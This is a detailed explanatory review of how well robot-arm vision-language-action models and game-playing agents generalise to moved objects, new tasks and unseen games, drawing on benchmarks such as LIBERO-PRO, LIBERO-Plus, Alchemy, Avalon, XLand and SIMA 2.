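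Moving the camera is a small test of geometry, and no agent in Dai and colleagues' study reached more than 40% of the targets when the camera was moved. The change didn't affect the positions of the ball or the arm, so the same movements would have worked, but everything appeared in a different part of the image. Training with random colours and textures raised the Fetch arm's success rate only from about 0% to between 9% and 15%, and it didn't help the Jaco arm.

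## What happens when a benchmark barely moves its objects?

LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot-arm tasks, starts its test episodes with the objects almost exactly where they stood in training. Many models succeed in more than 90% of these episodes, yet some of them fail nearly every time once two objects swap places. A high score on LIBERO can therefore be misleading. However, most of these models learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than from reward, so these results are only weak evidence about how reinforcement learning behaves.

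### Fifty demonstrations of almost the same scene

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built the benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and should reuse its knowledge without forgetting earlier tasks. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by people who steered the arm by remote control. Most later work tests models on 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten:

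- **Spatial:** put one of two identical bowls on a plate. The bowls differ only in where they stand.
- **Object:** pick up a particular object, a different one in each task, and put it in a basket.
- **Goal:** do ten different things with the same objects in the same arrangement.
- **Long:** complete longer tasks with several steps.

The models are mostly *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output the arm's next movements. A VLA usually starts as a network trained on large amounts of images and text, then learns from robot demonstrations by behavioural cloning. In the standard test, it gets 50 attempts at each task. The VLAs pi0 and pi0.5 succeed in 94.2% and 96.9% of attempts, and the model from *Beyond Which* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) succeeds in 98.9%.

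The test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as the training tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only the objects' starting positions vary, by amounts too small to see. This is interpolation within a very narrow range, so a stored movement may still work.

When objects barely move between episodes, the data give a model no reason to separate what an object is from where it stands, as Singh and Kanjilal (2026) argue in *RageVLA*. If the salad dressing is always in the same place, "go to the salad dressing" and "go to that place" work equally well as rules. The instruction can become redundant too. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that a demonstration with hundreds of frames provides hundreds of image-action pairs but only one instruction. If the scene already shows which task it is, the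 model can learn to ignore the words. In an early sign of this, Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that meaningful task descriptions worked no better for their robots than task numbers.

### Swapping the objects

Zhou and colleagues changed one aspect of the LIBERO tasks at a time: the objects' colour, texture or size, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. They tested each model in 50 episodes per task. The table shows success rates averaged over the four suites, using leaderboard results that Singh and Kanjilal reproduce.

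| Model | Object appearance | Wording | Surroundings | Positions | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| pi0 | 91% | 91% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| pi0.5 | 96% | 96% | 53% | 21% | 1% |

In the position test, objects swap places, so another object stands where the target used to be. Only pi0.5 had any success, from 8% on the Long suite to 38% on the Goal suite. Averaging all five columns would hide this failure. OpenVLA averages 52%, although it never succeeded when the objects moved or the task changed.

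The zeros in the last column are less reliable. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's software reads the instruction from the task's file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A model can therefore receive the old instruction but be marked on the new goal, so it would fail even if it followed the instruction perfectly. They could not establish which leaderboard results this affects. They cite an independent rerun, reported in an online discussion, in which pi0.5 scored 4% with the old instructions and 26% with the new ones, still a steep fall from 96.9%.

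Zhou and colleagues also moved only the target object, by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and pi0 fell to zero when the object moved more than about 0.2 units, and that of pi0.5 fell to zero beyond about 0.4. Zhou and colleagues did not define the unit, but Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the benchmark's files that 0.1 is 7 centimetres, so the limits are about 14 and 28 centimetres.

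When Singh and Kanjilal reran this test with pi0.5, success fell gradually as the objects were moved farther. It was about 91% at 7 centimetres, 60% at 14, between 19% and 40% at 21 (depending on the direction), and about 9% at 28. At 35 centimetres it was zero, though half of those episodes were impossible for any robot, for example because the object was out of reach. An arm that exactly repeated a stored movement should miss most objects at 7 centimetres, so pi0.5 seems to adjust to where the object is, but only near the positions it knows.

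### Removing the object and scrambling the instruction

A low score can have many causes. The robot may not recognise the object in its new place, or may recognise it but be unable to grasp it from there. To see what a model does when the scene no longer matches its training, Zhou and colleagues altered the task "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" in three ways:

- They took the salad dressing away. The arm went to its usual place and grasped at empty air.
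- They put alphabet soup there instead. The arm picked up the soup.
- They replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters. The arm made almost the same movement as before and grasped the salad dressing.

They also saw the arm reach for an object's old position after they had moved the object.

This is better evidence of replay than a low score, because the arm made one particular wrong movement, the one from training. Merely failing to recognise the salad dressing would not explain why the arm went to the spot where it used to be. The other two observations are weaker evidence. No demonstration showed the robot what to do when the named object is missing, so taking the soup may be as reasonable as any other response. The nonsense instruction shows that the model did not need the words, but it could still have been locating the salad dressing. Zhou and colleagues also report these tests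 only as examples, without naming the model or giving the number of trials.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) report success rates from similar tests. When they blacked out all the camera images, success fell to nearly zero, so the models were not doing open-loop replay, which needs no images. If the models were reproducing movements from training, they needed familiar images to do it.

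Fei and colleagues then changed the target to another object in the same scene, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success again fell to nearly zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object. Unlike the test in which the arm grasped at empty air, this one could be completed correctly.

They also left the instruction blank. The model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, and they report a large loss only on the Long suite. It is surprising that the Goal suite showed no large loss, because all ten of its tasks share one arrangement of objects, and a robot without an instruction should be unable to tell which task to do.

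### Seven factors in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus changes seven factors separately: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background textures, image noise, and object layout. The first three rows of the table come from Fei and colleagues. The last three show models from 2025 and 2026. Zhang and colleagues reported the results for pi0.5 and W³H-VLA, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reported those for the other model.

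| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Robot pose | Layout | Wording | Light | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| pi0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| pi0.5 | 96.9 | 75.8 | 79.4 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 89.6 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 58.4 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 96.4 |
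| W³H-VLA | 98.9 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 90.2 |

(OpenVLA's 76.5% on the unchanged tasks is well below its 97% on LIBERO-PRO's reworded ones, so the two results probably come from different versions of the model.)

The early models had the most trouble with changes to the camera and the robot's starting pose. Part of the difference between models comes from their sensors. The camera test moves only the camera that views the whole scene, so a robot with a second camera on its wrist keeps one familiar view. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success in this test drops from 59.7% to 16.8%. Three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of episodes using the wrist camera when the scene camera was blacked out.

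*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of how a model's design affects its score on a factor. The policy receives the target's location as a region of the image and learns which arm movement goes with each region. Moving the camera broke this link, and success fell from 88.6% to 9.8%. Rewording the instruction did not lower success, because a separate planner turned every version into the same short command before the policy received it.

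A model can do well on one test of moved objects and badly on another. pi0.5 scores 87% on LIBERO-Plus's layout factor but only 21% on LIBERO-PRO's position test, where a different object stands in the target's old place. Some of LIBERO-Plus's layout episodes add distracting objects, which several models largely ignore, while others move the target, which hurts those models much more. This mix probably helps explain the gap.

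### How the 2026 models improved

Zhang and colleagues gave pi0.5 features from two more pretrained networks, one that estimates distances and one that captures the shapes of objects. They trained the resulting model, W³H-VLA, only on LIBERO's own demonstrations, and it succeeded in 88.2% of LIBERO-Plus episodes, compared with 85.7% for pi0.5. The extra spatial information raised the layout score by only 1.5 percentage points, less than the 5.3-point gain on reworded instructions. On LIBERO-PRO, the model scored 62.2% overall, up from 53.3%.

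The ΔWAM method trains a robot to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. Much of any future image, such as the wall behind the table, stays the same whatever the robot does. To find the parts that depend on the robot's actions, a second network generates the outcomes of eight slightly different movements. Training then penalises prediction errors more heavily in those parts. Average success on LIBERO-Plus was 87.8% with this extra penalty and 79.0% without it.

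The model scores 96.2% when the robot's pose changes, but still only 58.4% when the layout changes and 60.9% when the camera changes. Its overall figure of 87.8% also looks high, because the plain average of its scores for all factors is 83.4%. The plain average for pi0.5 in the same comparison is 86.5%. The overall figure pools all episodes, so factors with more episodes count for more, but for every other model listed, the pooled figure is at most about 0.1 points above the plain average.

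The weakness on layout may be specific to this benchmark. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar test for two-armed robots, *ΔWAM* reports 91.3% for changed layouts, the best in its comparison, but only 19.1% with the camera moved.

Reruns of the same model can also differ by more than these improvements. *ΔWAM* lists two sets of results for pi0, with 13.8% and 61.0% on the camera factor.

### Does training on random layouts make the test easier?

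Singh and Kanjilal took the most direct approach and moved the objects during training. They cut each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching a bottle or carrying it to a basket, and linked each phase to the object it concerns. A program then rearranged the scene and adapted the gripper's path:

T′_gripper = T′_object · T_object⁻¹ · T_gripper.

Each T stands for a pose, and the primes mark the new scene. The last two terms give the gripper's pose relative to the object in the demonstration, and the first applies it to the object's new pose. If the bottle moves 20 centimetres to the left and turns by 90 degrees, the grasping path moves and turns with it. The program joined the phases, ran the result in the simulator and kept only successful attempts. This produced 132,610 training runs from LIBERO's 50 demonstrations per task. In about 70% of attempts, objects could be placed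 anywhere within the robot's reach.

The policy they trained, RageVLA, also receives a list of the objects and their positions, which a separate vision system extracts from the camera images. On LIBERO-PRO, it succeeded in 59% of episodes with swapped positions, compared with 21% for pi0.5, and in 86% with new surroundings, compared with 53% for pi0.5. When the target had moved 28 centimetres in one direction, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of episodes and pi0.5 in 10.5%.

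For RageVLA, however, moved objects are within the training distribution. Singh and Kanjilal did not use LIBERO-PRO's files or swap objects deliberately, but they note that random placement can produce a swapped layout. The exact layouts are probably new to the policy, but the positions lie within the range it trained on, so the test now measures interpolation. The same applies to the new surroundings, because the program also moved tasks into LIBERO's other rooms and onto its other tables.

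RageVLA did worse than pi0.5, at 72% against 96%, when tested on changes in the objects' appearance, the one factor not randomised in training. We would expect this if the policy had become robust mainly to the variation it was trained on.

RageVLA's 59% is still useful evidence that it can handle rearranged tables. But pi0.5 learned from LIBERO scenes in which almost nothing moved, so its 21% measures how well it copes with a kind of change it had hardly seen. Singh and Kanjilal did not test the design and the new data separately, so the 38-point difference doesn't show that RageVLA's design would learn more from the same data.

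To check whether RageVLA was replaying movements, they left the camera images unchanged but gave each object in the list the position of another. Even in LIBERO's original layouts, where a stored movement should work best, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was acting on the positions in the list. It did not depend on them entirely, though, since deleting the list made no difference in the original layouts and still left 69% success in the swapped layouts.

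ASPIRE, another 2026 system, uses a large language model to write a program for each task, test it on practice layouts and correct it, instead of learning a fixed policy. According to Singh and Kanjilal, ASPIRE with its strongest language model comes close to full success on LIBERO-PRO's changed positions and tasks, though the protocols differ. In one experiment, each task took the most successful models about an hour and cost $12 to $18.

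### Does learning from reward help?

Two comparisons give conflicting evidence on whether trial and error produces more robust policies than imitation. It might do so because a robot that makes its own mistakes gets practice at recovering from them.

RIPT-VLA takes OpenVLA-OFT, a model trained on demonstrations, and trains it further with a reward for success. In tests by Fei and colleagues, the extra training made almost no difference. With a changed robot pose, RIPT-VLA succeeded in 36.7% of episodes, compared with 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. With a changed layout, it succeeded in 76.5%, compared with 77.1%. OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary LIBERO episodes, so there were few failures left to learn from, and practice in nearly fixed scenes does little to prepare a robot for others.

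In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that reasons in text and can interpret images, to control a robot arm without demonstrations. In each round, the model looks at the camera images, reasons about what to do, and outputs the next pose for the gripper. A conventional controller then moves the arm there.

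The reward R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model makes eight attempts from the same starting state, and attempt i is credited with

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the decisions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, and the program discards the group. The untrained model succeeded in only 1.6% of episodes, so Tang and colleagues left out the Long suite at first and added it once the model had begun to solve some of its tasks.

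The table compares the result with pi0.5, using the figures that Tang and colleagues took from earlier work.

| Test | pi0.5 (imitation) | Qwen3.8-27B (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unchanged | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| New task | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Changed object appearance | 96.0% | 60.2% |

The model trained by reward is worse at the original tasks but loses only 17 percentage points when objects swap places, compared with 76 for pi0.5. Neither model had practised on the rearranged scenes, so training on LIBERO's narrow range of layouts does not always produce a policy that fails outside it. (The gap on new tasks is probably too large, since pi0.5 reached 26% in the rerun that gave it the new instructions.)

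It is much less clear that training by reward caused the robustness. The two models started from different networks and control the arm in different ways, and only Qwen3.8-27B reasons at length before each move. When Tang and colleagues made it reason less, its success rate on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which they did not train on LIBERO, succeeded in 80.6% of episodes at its highest reasoning setting. General knowledge and reasoning may therefore account for much of the robustness. A fairer test would be to train two copies of the same starting model in the same scenes, one on demonstrations and the other by reward.

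Training with reward also did not make the model robust to every change in starting state. On LIBERO-Plus, its success rate fell by 36.5 percentage points, to about 38%, when the arm started in a different pose. In the same test, pi0.5, which learned by imitation, succeeded in nearly 80% of episodes.

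## Can agents handle new combinations and new tasks?

Agents can often apply a familiar action to an object they have never used it on, if they have practised the action on enough other objects. Results on entirely new tasks are more mixed. They are also harder to interpret for the latest agents, because these agents contain large models that were probably pretrained on text and pictures about the games researchers use to test them.

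Shuffling positions and colours within one task can't show whether an agent can handle new combinations or new tasks. In the Baseball task, all of R2D3's training episodes called for the same seven steps in the same order. The agent may have learned to pick things up as a separate skill that it could use elsewhere, or it may have learned the whole routine as one block. Its score in any room the generator can produce would be the same in both cases.

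Experimenters can test whether an agent handles new combinations by withholding one from training. For example, they might train the agent to lift pencils and find helicopters, then tell it to lift a helicopter. This is combinatorial interpolation, but the combination is of a verb and a noun instead of distance and brightness. Experimenters can also withhold a whole task, as in LIBERO-PRO's tests with changed goals, or a whole game.

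### Lifting a helicopter for the first time

*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested new combinations in a simulated room built with Unity. The agent sees the room in first person and receives a written instruction to "find" or "lift" a named object, which is one of two placed at random. To "find" the object, the agent has to come within two metres and keep looking at it for five time steps without lifting it. To "lift" the object, the agent has to hold it more than half a metre up for two seconds. If the agent chooses the wrong object, the episode ends without a reward.

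The agents practised finding 43 objects but lifting only 31 of them, mostly household items such as mugs and pencils. When Hill and colleagues then told them to lift the other 12, mostly vehicles, the agents did so almost perfectly.

Lifting is easy to transfer to new objects because, in this simulator, the movement hardly depends on the object's shape. The agents mainly had to connect "lift" with the object named. Placing objects is harder. In the second experiment, the room also contained a bed and a tray, and the agent had to put one of three small objects on one or the other, as instructed. It had to carry the object over, avoid obstacles such as the headboard and let go gently. The agents practised placing about 18 objects and had only ever lifted another ten. They placed these ten correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked an object at random.

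The result was much weaker with fewer objects. When Hill and colleagues cut the set to ten and let the agents practise placing only three, the agents succeeded with the other seven 63% of the time, though they carried out the practised instructions almost perfectly. With only three examples, an agent can probably learn "put the mug on the bed" as a single unit, without learning what "put" means by itself.

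### Why the grid world was harder

Hill and colleagues chose the smaller set so they could run the same experiment in a two-dimensional grid world. The agent sees the whole 9-by-9 grid from above, picks up an object by moving onto its square, and puts it down by walking to the bed. The task has the same logic and needs far fewer steps, yet the agents were worse at new combinations than in the 3D version.

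| Environment | Practised instructions | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, whole grid seen from above | 99% | 40% |
| Grid world, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room | 99% | 63% |

Most of the difference disappeared when the view moved with the agent. In the fixed view, carrying a mug in the top left corner and carrying it in the bottom right produce different images, and the agent has to learn that both show the same action. In a centred view, the agent and whatever it is carrying are always in the middle.

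A centred view also hides part of the grid, which might have forced the agents to rely more on memory. To rule this out, Hill and colleagues enlarged the centred view until it always covered the whole room. Success on new combinations was 64%, so the gain came from the centring. (Each condition had only five agents and some of the results varied widely, so the small differences between 60, 63 and 64% mean little.)

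Moving around seems to help too. In another task, an agent had to walk to an object described by colour and shape, such as a red hat, when no object in training had that combination. It was right every time, while a similar network that had to pick the object from a single still image was right 80% of the time. The moving agent sees each object from many distances and angles, which works like extra training data. Poor results on new combinations in a grid world or with still images are therefore weak evidence that first-person 3D agents would also do poorly.

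### "Not a box"

Hill and colleagues' agents struggled most with negation. When told to find something that was "not a box", an agent had to go to the other object in the room. The agents learned to find every object by name but practised negated instructions with only some of the names. Hill and colleagues then tested them on negated instructions with eight other names.

| Words negated in training | Accuracy on those words | Accuracy on new words |
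|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

An agent that guesses between two objects in a room is right half the time. After training on six words, the agents did worse than guessing and usually went to the racket when told to find something that was not a racket.

Hill and colleagues suspect that the agents learned each negated phrase as a list of the other objects. If the six words are basketball, book, bottle, candle, comb and block, then "not a book" can mean "go to a basketball, bottle, candle, comb or block". This works throughout training without giving "not" a meaning of its own. But an agent with no list for "not a racket" should guess, so the lists don't explain why it would prefer the racket. The preference probably comes from the ordinary instructions. The agents had learned to go to the racket whenever the instruction contained "racket", and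 had no experience of "not" changing that.

Training on more words made the lists longer and more numerous, so a general rule became easier to learn than the lists. Accuracy on the practised words fell slightly, but accuracy on new words nearly doubled. Even after training on 100 words, the agents got more than one in five new cases wrong.

### Rules that change every episode

A generator can also randomise a task's hidden rules, so the agent has to work them out during the episode. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) presents a 3D game of this kind. The agent stands at a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion can change the stone's size, colour or shape, and therefore its value, which ranges from −3 to +15 points. The agent receives those points when it drops the stone into the cauldron.

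Each episode has a "chemistry" that determines what each potion does and which stones are valuable. There are 167,424 possible chemistries. An episode has ten one-minute trials, each with new stones and potions but the same chemistry, so a good player experiments early and uses the results later. Some rules hold in every chemistry. For example, the red and green potions always have opposite effects, so trying one gives information about the other.

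Wang and colleagues tested two established reinforcement learning agents, IMPALA and VMPO. They compared both agents with an "ideal observer", a program that has the regularities built in and tracks every chemistry consistent with what has happened so far. They also wrote a simple strategy that dips a stone in random potions until it is worth 15 points, then moves on to the next stone.

| Player | Average score |
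|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140.2 |
| Random strategy | 145.7 |
| VMPO | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |

VMPO scores only slightly higher than a random strategy, even though its score is more than half of the ideal observer's. On a scale where the random strategy scores 0 and the ideal observer 100, VMPO scores about 8 and IMPALA about −4.

Training lasted about 4.4 million episodes, so each chemistry came up more than 25 times on average. Unfamiliar test chemistries therefore don't explain the agents' failure. An agent can't see at the start of an episode which chemistry applies, so it has to identify the chemistry before it can use a stored solution.

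Several follow-up tests with VMPO support this explanation. Wang and colleagues removed the 3D room and gave the agent a list of the stones and potions, from which it picked a pair to combine. It scored 155.4 in this simplified version, so neither vision nor movement was the main obstacle. VMPO's near-random dipping produced enough information to identify the chemistry, but the agent didn't use it. Unlike the ideal observer, it didn't need fewer potions in the tenth trial than in the first. When Wang and colleagues told the agent the chemistry in the simplified version, it scored close to the ideal observer, which suggests that it could plan once it knew the rules but had not learned to infer them.

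This kind of network can avoid the failure. When training also required the agent to report how many stones and potions of each type were present, its score in the simplified version approached the ideal observer's, with no extra information during the test. Having to report the chemistry helped less. Practice at counting stones and potions also helped in the 3D version, but the agent did best there when it also received information about the chemistry.

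### Combining skills in Avalon

When an agent fails at a new task, it may lack the skill, or the goal may be unclear to it. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) largely removes the second possibility by giving all 20 tasks in a 3D survival game the same goal, which is to find food and eat it. The reward is always the change in the agent's energy, and the physics and controls stay the same, so only the generated world differs between tasks. In the "climb" task, for instance, food appears only in places that the agent has to climb to.

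Albrecht and colleagues trained agents only on 16 basic tasks, never using the same world twice. Each basic task has at most one obstacle, such as a gap to jump or a predator to avoid. They then tested the agents on these tasks and on four combined tasks that require several skills in a row. They scaled the scores so that a random agent gets 0 and the average person gets 1.

*New worlds within a task.* The best agent, a version of IMPALA, averaged 0.27 on the basic tasks. It did well at eating food placed nearby (0.73), but scored 0.10 at building a bridge and 0 at throwing. Memorising worlds can't have inflated its training results, so these scores suggest that it never mastered most of the tasks.

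*Transfer between tasks.* Agents that trained only on climbing, descending or avoiding predators could not learn those tasks. Agents that trained on many tasks together partly learned all three, so practising easier tasks seems to have helped with harder ones.

The best agent averaged 0.04 on the combined tasks. Agents that had also trained on these tasks did no better on them than agents that had practised only the basic ones. With scores this close to zero, the comparison is very weak evidence that agents can combine separately learned skills without practice.

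The low scores don't prove that the agents can't combine skills either. Suppose an agent gets past any single obstacle 30% of the time and combines its skills perfectly. It would get past three obstacles in a row only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). A test of whether an agent can combine skills is informative only if the agent is already good at each skill, as Hill and colleagues' agents were.

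### New games from a fixed vocabulary

DeepMind's XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), also generates the goals. In each game, each of up to three players has a goal. Goals consist of simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere, holding a cube or seeing an opponent, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each player receives its goal as an input and earns a point for every time step in which the goal is met. The terrain, objects and other players also vary.

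After training on 700,000 games, the agent scored in every test game that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, neither of which it had seen in training. Stooke and colleagues saw it experiment with objects until it met its goal and then stop. The reward was not among its inputs, so it had to recognise success by comparing what it saw with the goal.

Scoring in every game is a low bar, however, because an agent only has to meet the goal for one of the 900 time steps in an episode. In some games, an agent that knocks objects about could do that by luck.

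A "new game" in XLand is a new combination of objects and relations that the agent already knows. In one version of capture the flag, for example, the agent has to get two particular cubes onto its own coloured floor. It had never trained on that game, but it had presumably met goals about cubes and floors many times. XLand therefore tests new combinations on a very large scale, but it does not test how the agent would handle an unfamiliar object or relation.

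In both Avalon and XLand, training worked only when the tasks changed to suit the agent's progress. Without a gradual increase in difficulty, IMPALA scored no better than random in Avalon. Stooke and colleagues report that training on a fixed distribution of tasks failed in XLand.

### Games that the agent never trained on

Newer agents play commercial games. A game by another studio has different graphics, menus and rules, and its designers did not plan for it to share a vocabulary with the training tasks.

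*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent of the same name built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini language model. The team trained the model further on recordings of people playing in seven commercial games and three research environments, then by reinforcement learning. The agent sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse, as a person would.

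In its training games, SIMA 2 was nearly as successful as experienced players. Those tests began from saved situations that were not in the training data, but the maps, menus and items were familiar. The team also ran a harder test in two games SIMA 2 had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA.

In both ASKA and Minecraft, SIMA 2's success rate was over 10 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. The earlier agent could do little in ASKA beyond opening the map or picking up something right beside it. In Minecraft it completed only two of 50 types of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26. This count doesn't show how reliable SIMA 2 was, since each type has 15 random starting situations and succeeding in one seems to be enough for the type to count as completed.

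People who had never played these games completed about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. These figures are for first attempts, because people were no longer beginners after two or three tasks. The SIMA Team suggest that their agent is approaching the level of a first-time player, but warn against comparing the scores too closely. People more often ran out of time, whereas the agent more often failed because it explored badly.

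SIMA 2 also played the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. No training game had such a device, but SIMA 2 worked out from on-screen prompts that it had to hold down the left mouse button to use it. A person told it what to do at each stage, so this did not test whether it could plan its way through the game.

### How new were these games to the agent?

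The SIMA Team kept ASKA and Minecraft out of the gameplay data, but Gemini had already been trained on vast amounts of internet material, and Minecraft is one of the most thoroughly documented games online. The team chose Minecraft partly to see how far the agent could draw on that knowledge. The human figure of 19% is not a like-for-like baseline, because the first-time players received only basic instructions, while SIMA 2 may well have known what a zombie looks like and which tool mines stone.

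ASKA is a better test because it is much less famous and came out only in June 2024. Even so, guides and videos could have appeared online and reached the model's training data before Google DeepMind published the results in December 2025.

Pretraining can't fully explain SIMA 2's results, because it evidently doesn't teach a model to move through a game. Without the additional training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. SIMA 2 most likely learned general control from the training games and took much of its knowledge of Minecraft from Gemini. If so, its results show that it can usefully apply known facts through familiar controls, but not that it can work out an unknown game.

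Worlds generated by Genie 3 avoid part of the problem, because the model creates each interactive world from a text description or an image, so no guide to it can exist. SIMA 2 could walk to named landmarks in generated photorealistic cities and landscapes, although it had previously acted only in games and research environments. The SIMA Team present these runs as examples without a success rate, and the scenes contain objects that any model trained on photographs will recognise, such as trees and houses.

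The team also let SIMA 2 practise in Genie 3's city scenes and tested it in natural ones. Its scores improved on most of the new tasks. In this experiment, however, Gemini judged the attempts as well as forming the core of the agent, so any blind spot they share would go unnoticed. (Google DeepMind has since announced a successor, Genie 4 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), with more advanced physics.)

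SIMA 2 also practised in ASKA. Gemini again scored its attempts, and the agent went from completing fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks to completing all of them. This shows it can learn a new game without human demonstrations, but the practice made ASKA a training game rather than an unseen one.

### Other tests on unseen games

Other research groups have found similar signs of transfer, with similar doubts about what was new to the agents. *Game-TARS* (2025) tested an agent on four simple 3D browser games, including a racing game and Temple Run. In most of the games, the agent came close to or beat the best score among at least four first-time human players. However, Temple Run is very well known, and these games have few controls.

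*3A-VLA* (2026) trained an agent on combat in one shooting game and tested it in six others without further training. The agent hit an enemy in 42.9% of trials in Valorant. In Minecraft, which looks very different, it did so in 25.7%, compared with 8.6% for plain imitation learning. It killed an enemy less often, in 10.6% to 21.4% of trials depending on the game. *3A-VLA* acknowledges that the underlying model's pretraining data may have included these games.

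One of its checks tests whether an agent follows its instructions or acts only on what it sees. The agent received two opposite instructions in the same Minecraft scene and had to carry out both correctly. Because the scene was the same both times, general knowledge of the game would not be enough to pass. The agent passed in 7.5% of scenes with a wall, 14.3% with a doorway and 17.8% with an enemy, compared with between 2.3% and 5.1% when the instructions were random. The instructions clearly had some effect, but the agent was far from following them reliably.

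*NitroGen* (2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher than that of a model trained from scratch. This is a relative improvement, so if the model trained from scratch succeeded in 20% of tasks, NitroGen would succeed in about 30% at best. The model trained from scratch must have practised the new game to succeed at all, and NitroGen presumably had the same practice. The result is therefore about learning a new game faster, not playing it without practice.

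Lumine 2, trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, seems to be the first agent to complete the main story of a modern big-budget game. Zou (2026), in *Lumine 2*, reports that it finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. The average player takes about 27.3 hours, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*. Lumine 2 had trained on Cyberpunk 2077, but it also finished the main story of the game's expansion, Phantom Liberty, which it had not trained on.

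The expansion has new missions and places, but its controls, menus and combat are those of the main game. Finishing it shows that the agent can handle many hours of new tasks in a familiar game. However, the expansion came out in 2023, so the training data of Qwen3.5-9B, the general model that Lumine 2 starts from, may include walkthroughs of it. The agent also made hours of progress in Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero, two games that were not in its gameplay data, but Zou does not report that it finished either.

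Story progress also differs from success rate, and the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns against treating the two as equivalent. An agent that can retry a fight until it wins may finish a game despite losing most fights on the first attempt. The survey includes results from GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 games. A novice human player succeeded in 55.3% of the tasks. The AI agents did worse, even though the game paused while they chose their next action, and they often got closer to the goal without reaching it.

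Zou finds that Lumine 2's recurring failures come from poor memory and from learning too little during play, and that basic control is no longer its main weakness. The VMPO agent's main problem in Alchemy was similar, since it produced the information it needed but didn't use it.

The variety of training games also seems to matter. Kaneko (2026), in the Japanese games site AUTOMATON, describes a study in which an AI learned from 1,600 hours of Minecraft and did not get better at other games. Minecraft's worlds all share the same controls, menus and rules, even though the game generates a new world for every player and lets people do many different things in it.

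## Can an agent pass for the wrong reason?

Randomising episodes exposes an agent's reliance on a feature only if the generator varies that feature separately from the goal. If two features appear together in every scene, an agent can follow either one and earn the same score, however many new episodes it plays. Researchers have found this problem in CoinRun and in a 3D world by testing agents in scenes that separated the two features.

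### A key beside a red wall

Suppose a generator builds square 3D rooms in which the agent has to pick up a key. It makes one wall red, chosen at random, and puts the key at the foot of that wall. It also draws the start pose, the other colours and the furniture afresh. At least two policies can solve these rooms:

- The *key policy* looks for the key and walks to it.
- The *wall policy* looks for the red wall and walks along it until it bumps into something it can pick up.

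If π_key and π_wall both succeed in 98% of 10,000 training rooms, both will also succeed in about 98% of 1,000 held-out rooms, or of a million more, so both have a generalisation gap of about zero. The generator never places the key away from the red wall (p(c) = 0 for every such room), so no set of rooms it produces can separate J(π_key, C) from J(π_wall, C).

An experimenter can distinguish a policy that heads for the key from one that heads for a red wall by adding a room with a red north wall and the key beside a grey wall in the south. The key policy goes south and the wall policy goes north.

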